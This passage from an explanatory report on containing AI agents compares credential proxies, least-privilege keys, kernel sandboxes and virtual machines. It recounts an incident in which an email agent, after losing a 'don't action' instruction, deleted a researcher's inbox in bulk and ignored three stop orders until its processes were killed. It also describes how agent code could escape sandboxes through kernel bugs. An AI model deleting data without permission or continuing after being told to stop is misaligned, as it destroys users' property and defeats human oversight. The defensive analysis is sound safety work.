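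CrowdStrike keeps real keys out of the agent's process and has a proxy add them to outgoing requests. This stops the agent from copying a key, but a misled agent can still misuse the key through the proxy. NVIDIA recommends starting with no credentials and supplying only those the current task needs, preferably short-lived ones. For GitHub, that could mean a read-only key for one project. GitHub would enforce that limit, which a local kernel can't do.

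The deleted email case shows what happens when a remote service has no such limit. OWASP presents it as an example of an agent with too much authority. Willison (2026) adds important details by reproducing the original posts by Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose email was deleted.

Yue had asked the OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the conversation to make room, and according to Yue, the summary left out the instruction. The agent then began deleting old email in bulk.

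A screenshot shows that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then ordered it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept running commands. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when Yue killed all the processes on the machine. The agent wrote that it had broken the instruction. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* adds that the inbox held personal email.

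The lost summary is Yue's own explanation, but it fits the 28 reports Zhong and colleagues found in which an instruction had dropped out of the model's context. The messages may have been recoverable, since a comment in one of the commands refers to moving them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days.

The model followed the instruction in a trial on a small inbox and failed only with more data, so testers can't assume that success under easy conditions will carry over to harder ones. A limit outside the model doesn't depend on how long the conversation gets. Landlock couldn't have enforced such a limit here, because reading and deleting email can use the same encrypted connection. But Google offers a read-only permission for Gmail, which would have blocked the deletions whatever the agent attempted.

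### One kernel behind every rule

On one machine, the same kernel enforces file permissions, access control lists, Landlock, seccomp filters and cgroups, so a program that exploits a kernel bug to take control of the kernel can bypass them all at once. Containers and bubblewrap have the same weakness. NVIDIA considers this weakness serious for agents because the code they write and run can attack the kernel directly.

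A virtual machine reduces this risk by running the agent on a separate kernel. A program called a hypervisor keeps that kernel apart from the host, so an attacker who takes it over still has to get past the hypervisor. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that start quickly, and Kata Containers runs containers inside virtual machines. NVIDIA considers gVisor, an option in Gemini CLI, better than sharing the host's kernel but potentially weaker than full virtualisation.

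The published advice differs in how far it goes:

- **NVIDIA** lists virtualisation as a recommended control, not as one of its three mandatory ones. Where possible, it wants the agent kept apart from the host's kernel at all times.
- **CrowdStrike** gives every harness its own virtual machine and never uses ward without the container and virtual machine around it. High-risk work also gets a separate cloud account.
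- The **NSA** tells organisations to isolate each MCP tool with operating-system controls such as seccomp and to deny access to paths it doesn't need. It adds a filtering proxy for outgoing connections, checks on tool parameters and detailed logs. It doesn't mention virtual machines.

CrowdStrike's virtual machine is one of seven layers, along with a restricted network, containers with system call filters, ward, a check on MCP calls, a check on shell commands, and limits on time, spending and volume. The containers' filters and ward's Landlock rules share the virtual machine's kernel, so one kernel bug could defeat both, although CrowdStrike describes all seven layers as independent. The virtual machine's outer boundary and the network restrictions would still hold. CrowdStrike reports that none of its attacking agents has escaped, but does not say how many runs it did.

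A well-tested process sandbox seems reasonable for a developer who supervises an agent on a familiar project. A virtual machine makes more sense when the agent runs unattended, handles code from strangers or looks for security flaws. NVIDIA expects the delay a virtual machine adds to be small compared with the time a model takes to respond. It also advises rebuilding long-lived sandboxes on a schedule, for example weekly for virtual machines, because keys and code from old projects accumulate in them.

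A virtual machine doesn't limit access that the user deliberately gives to the agent inside it. If the user shares the project folder with the virtual machine, the agent can still delete the project, and if the agent has full access to an email account, it can still empty the inbox.
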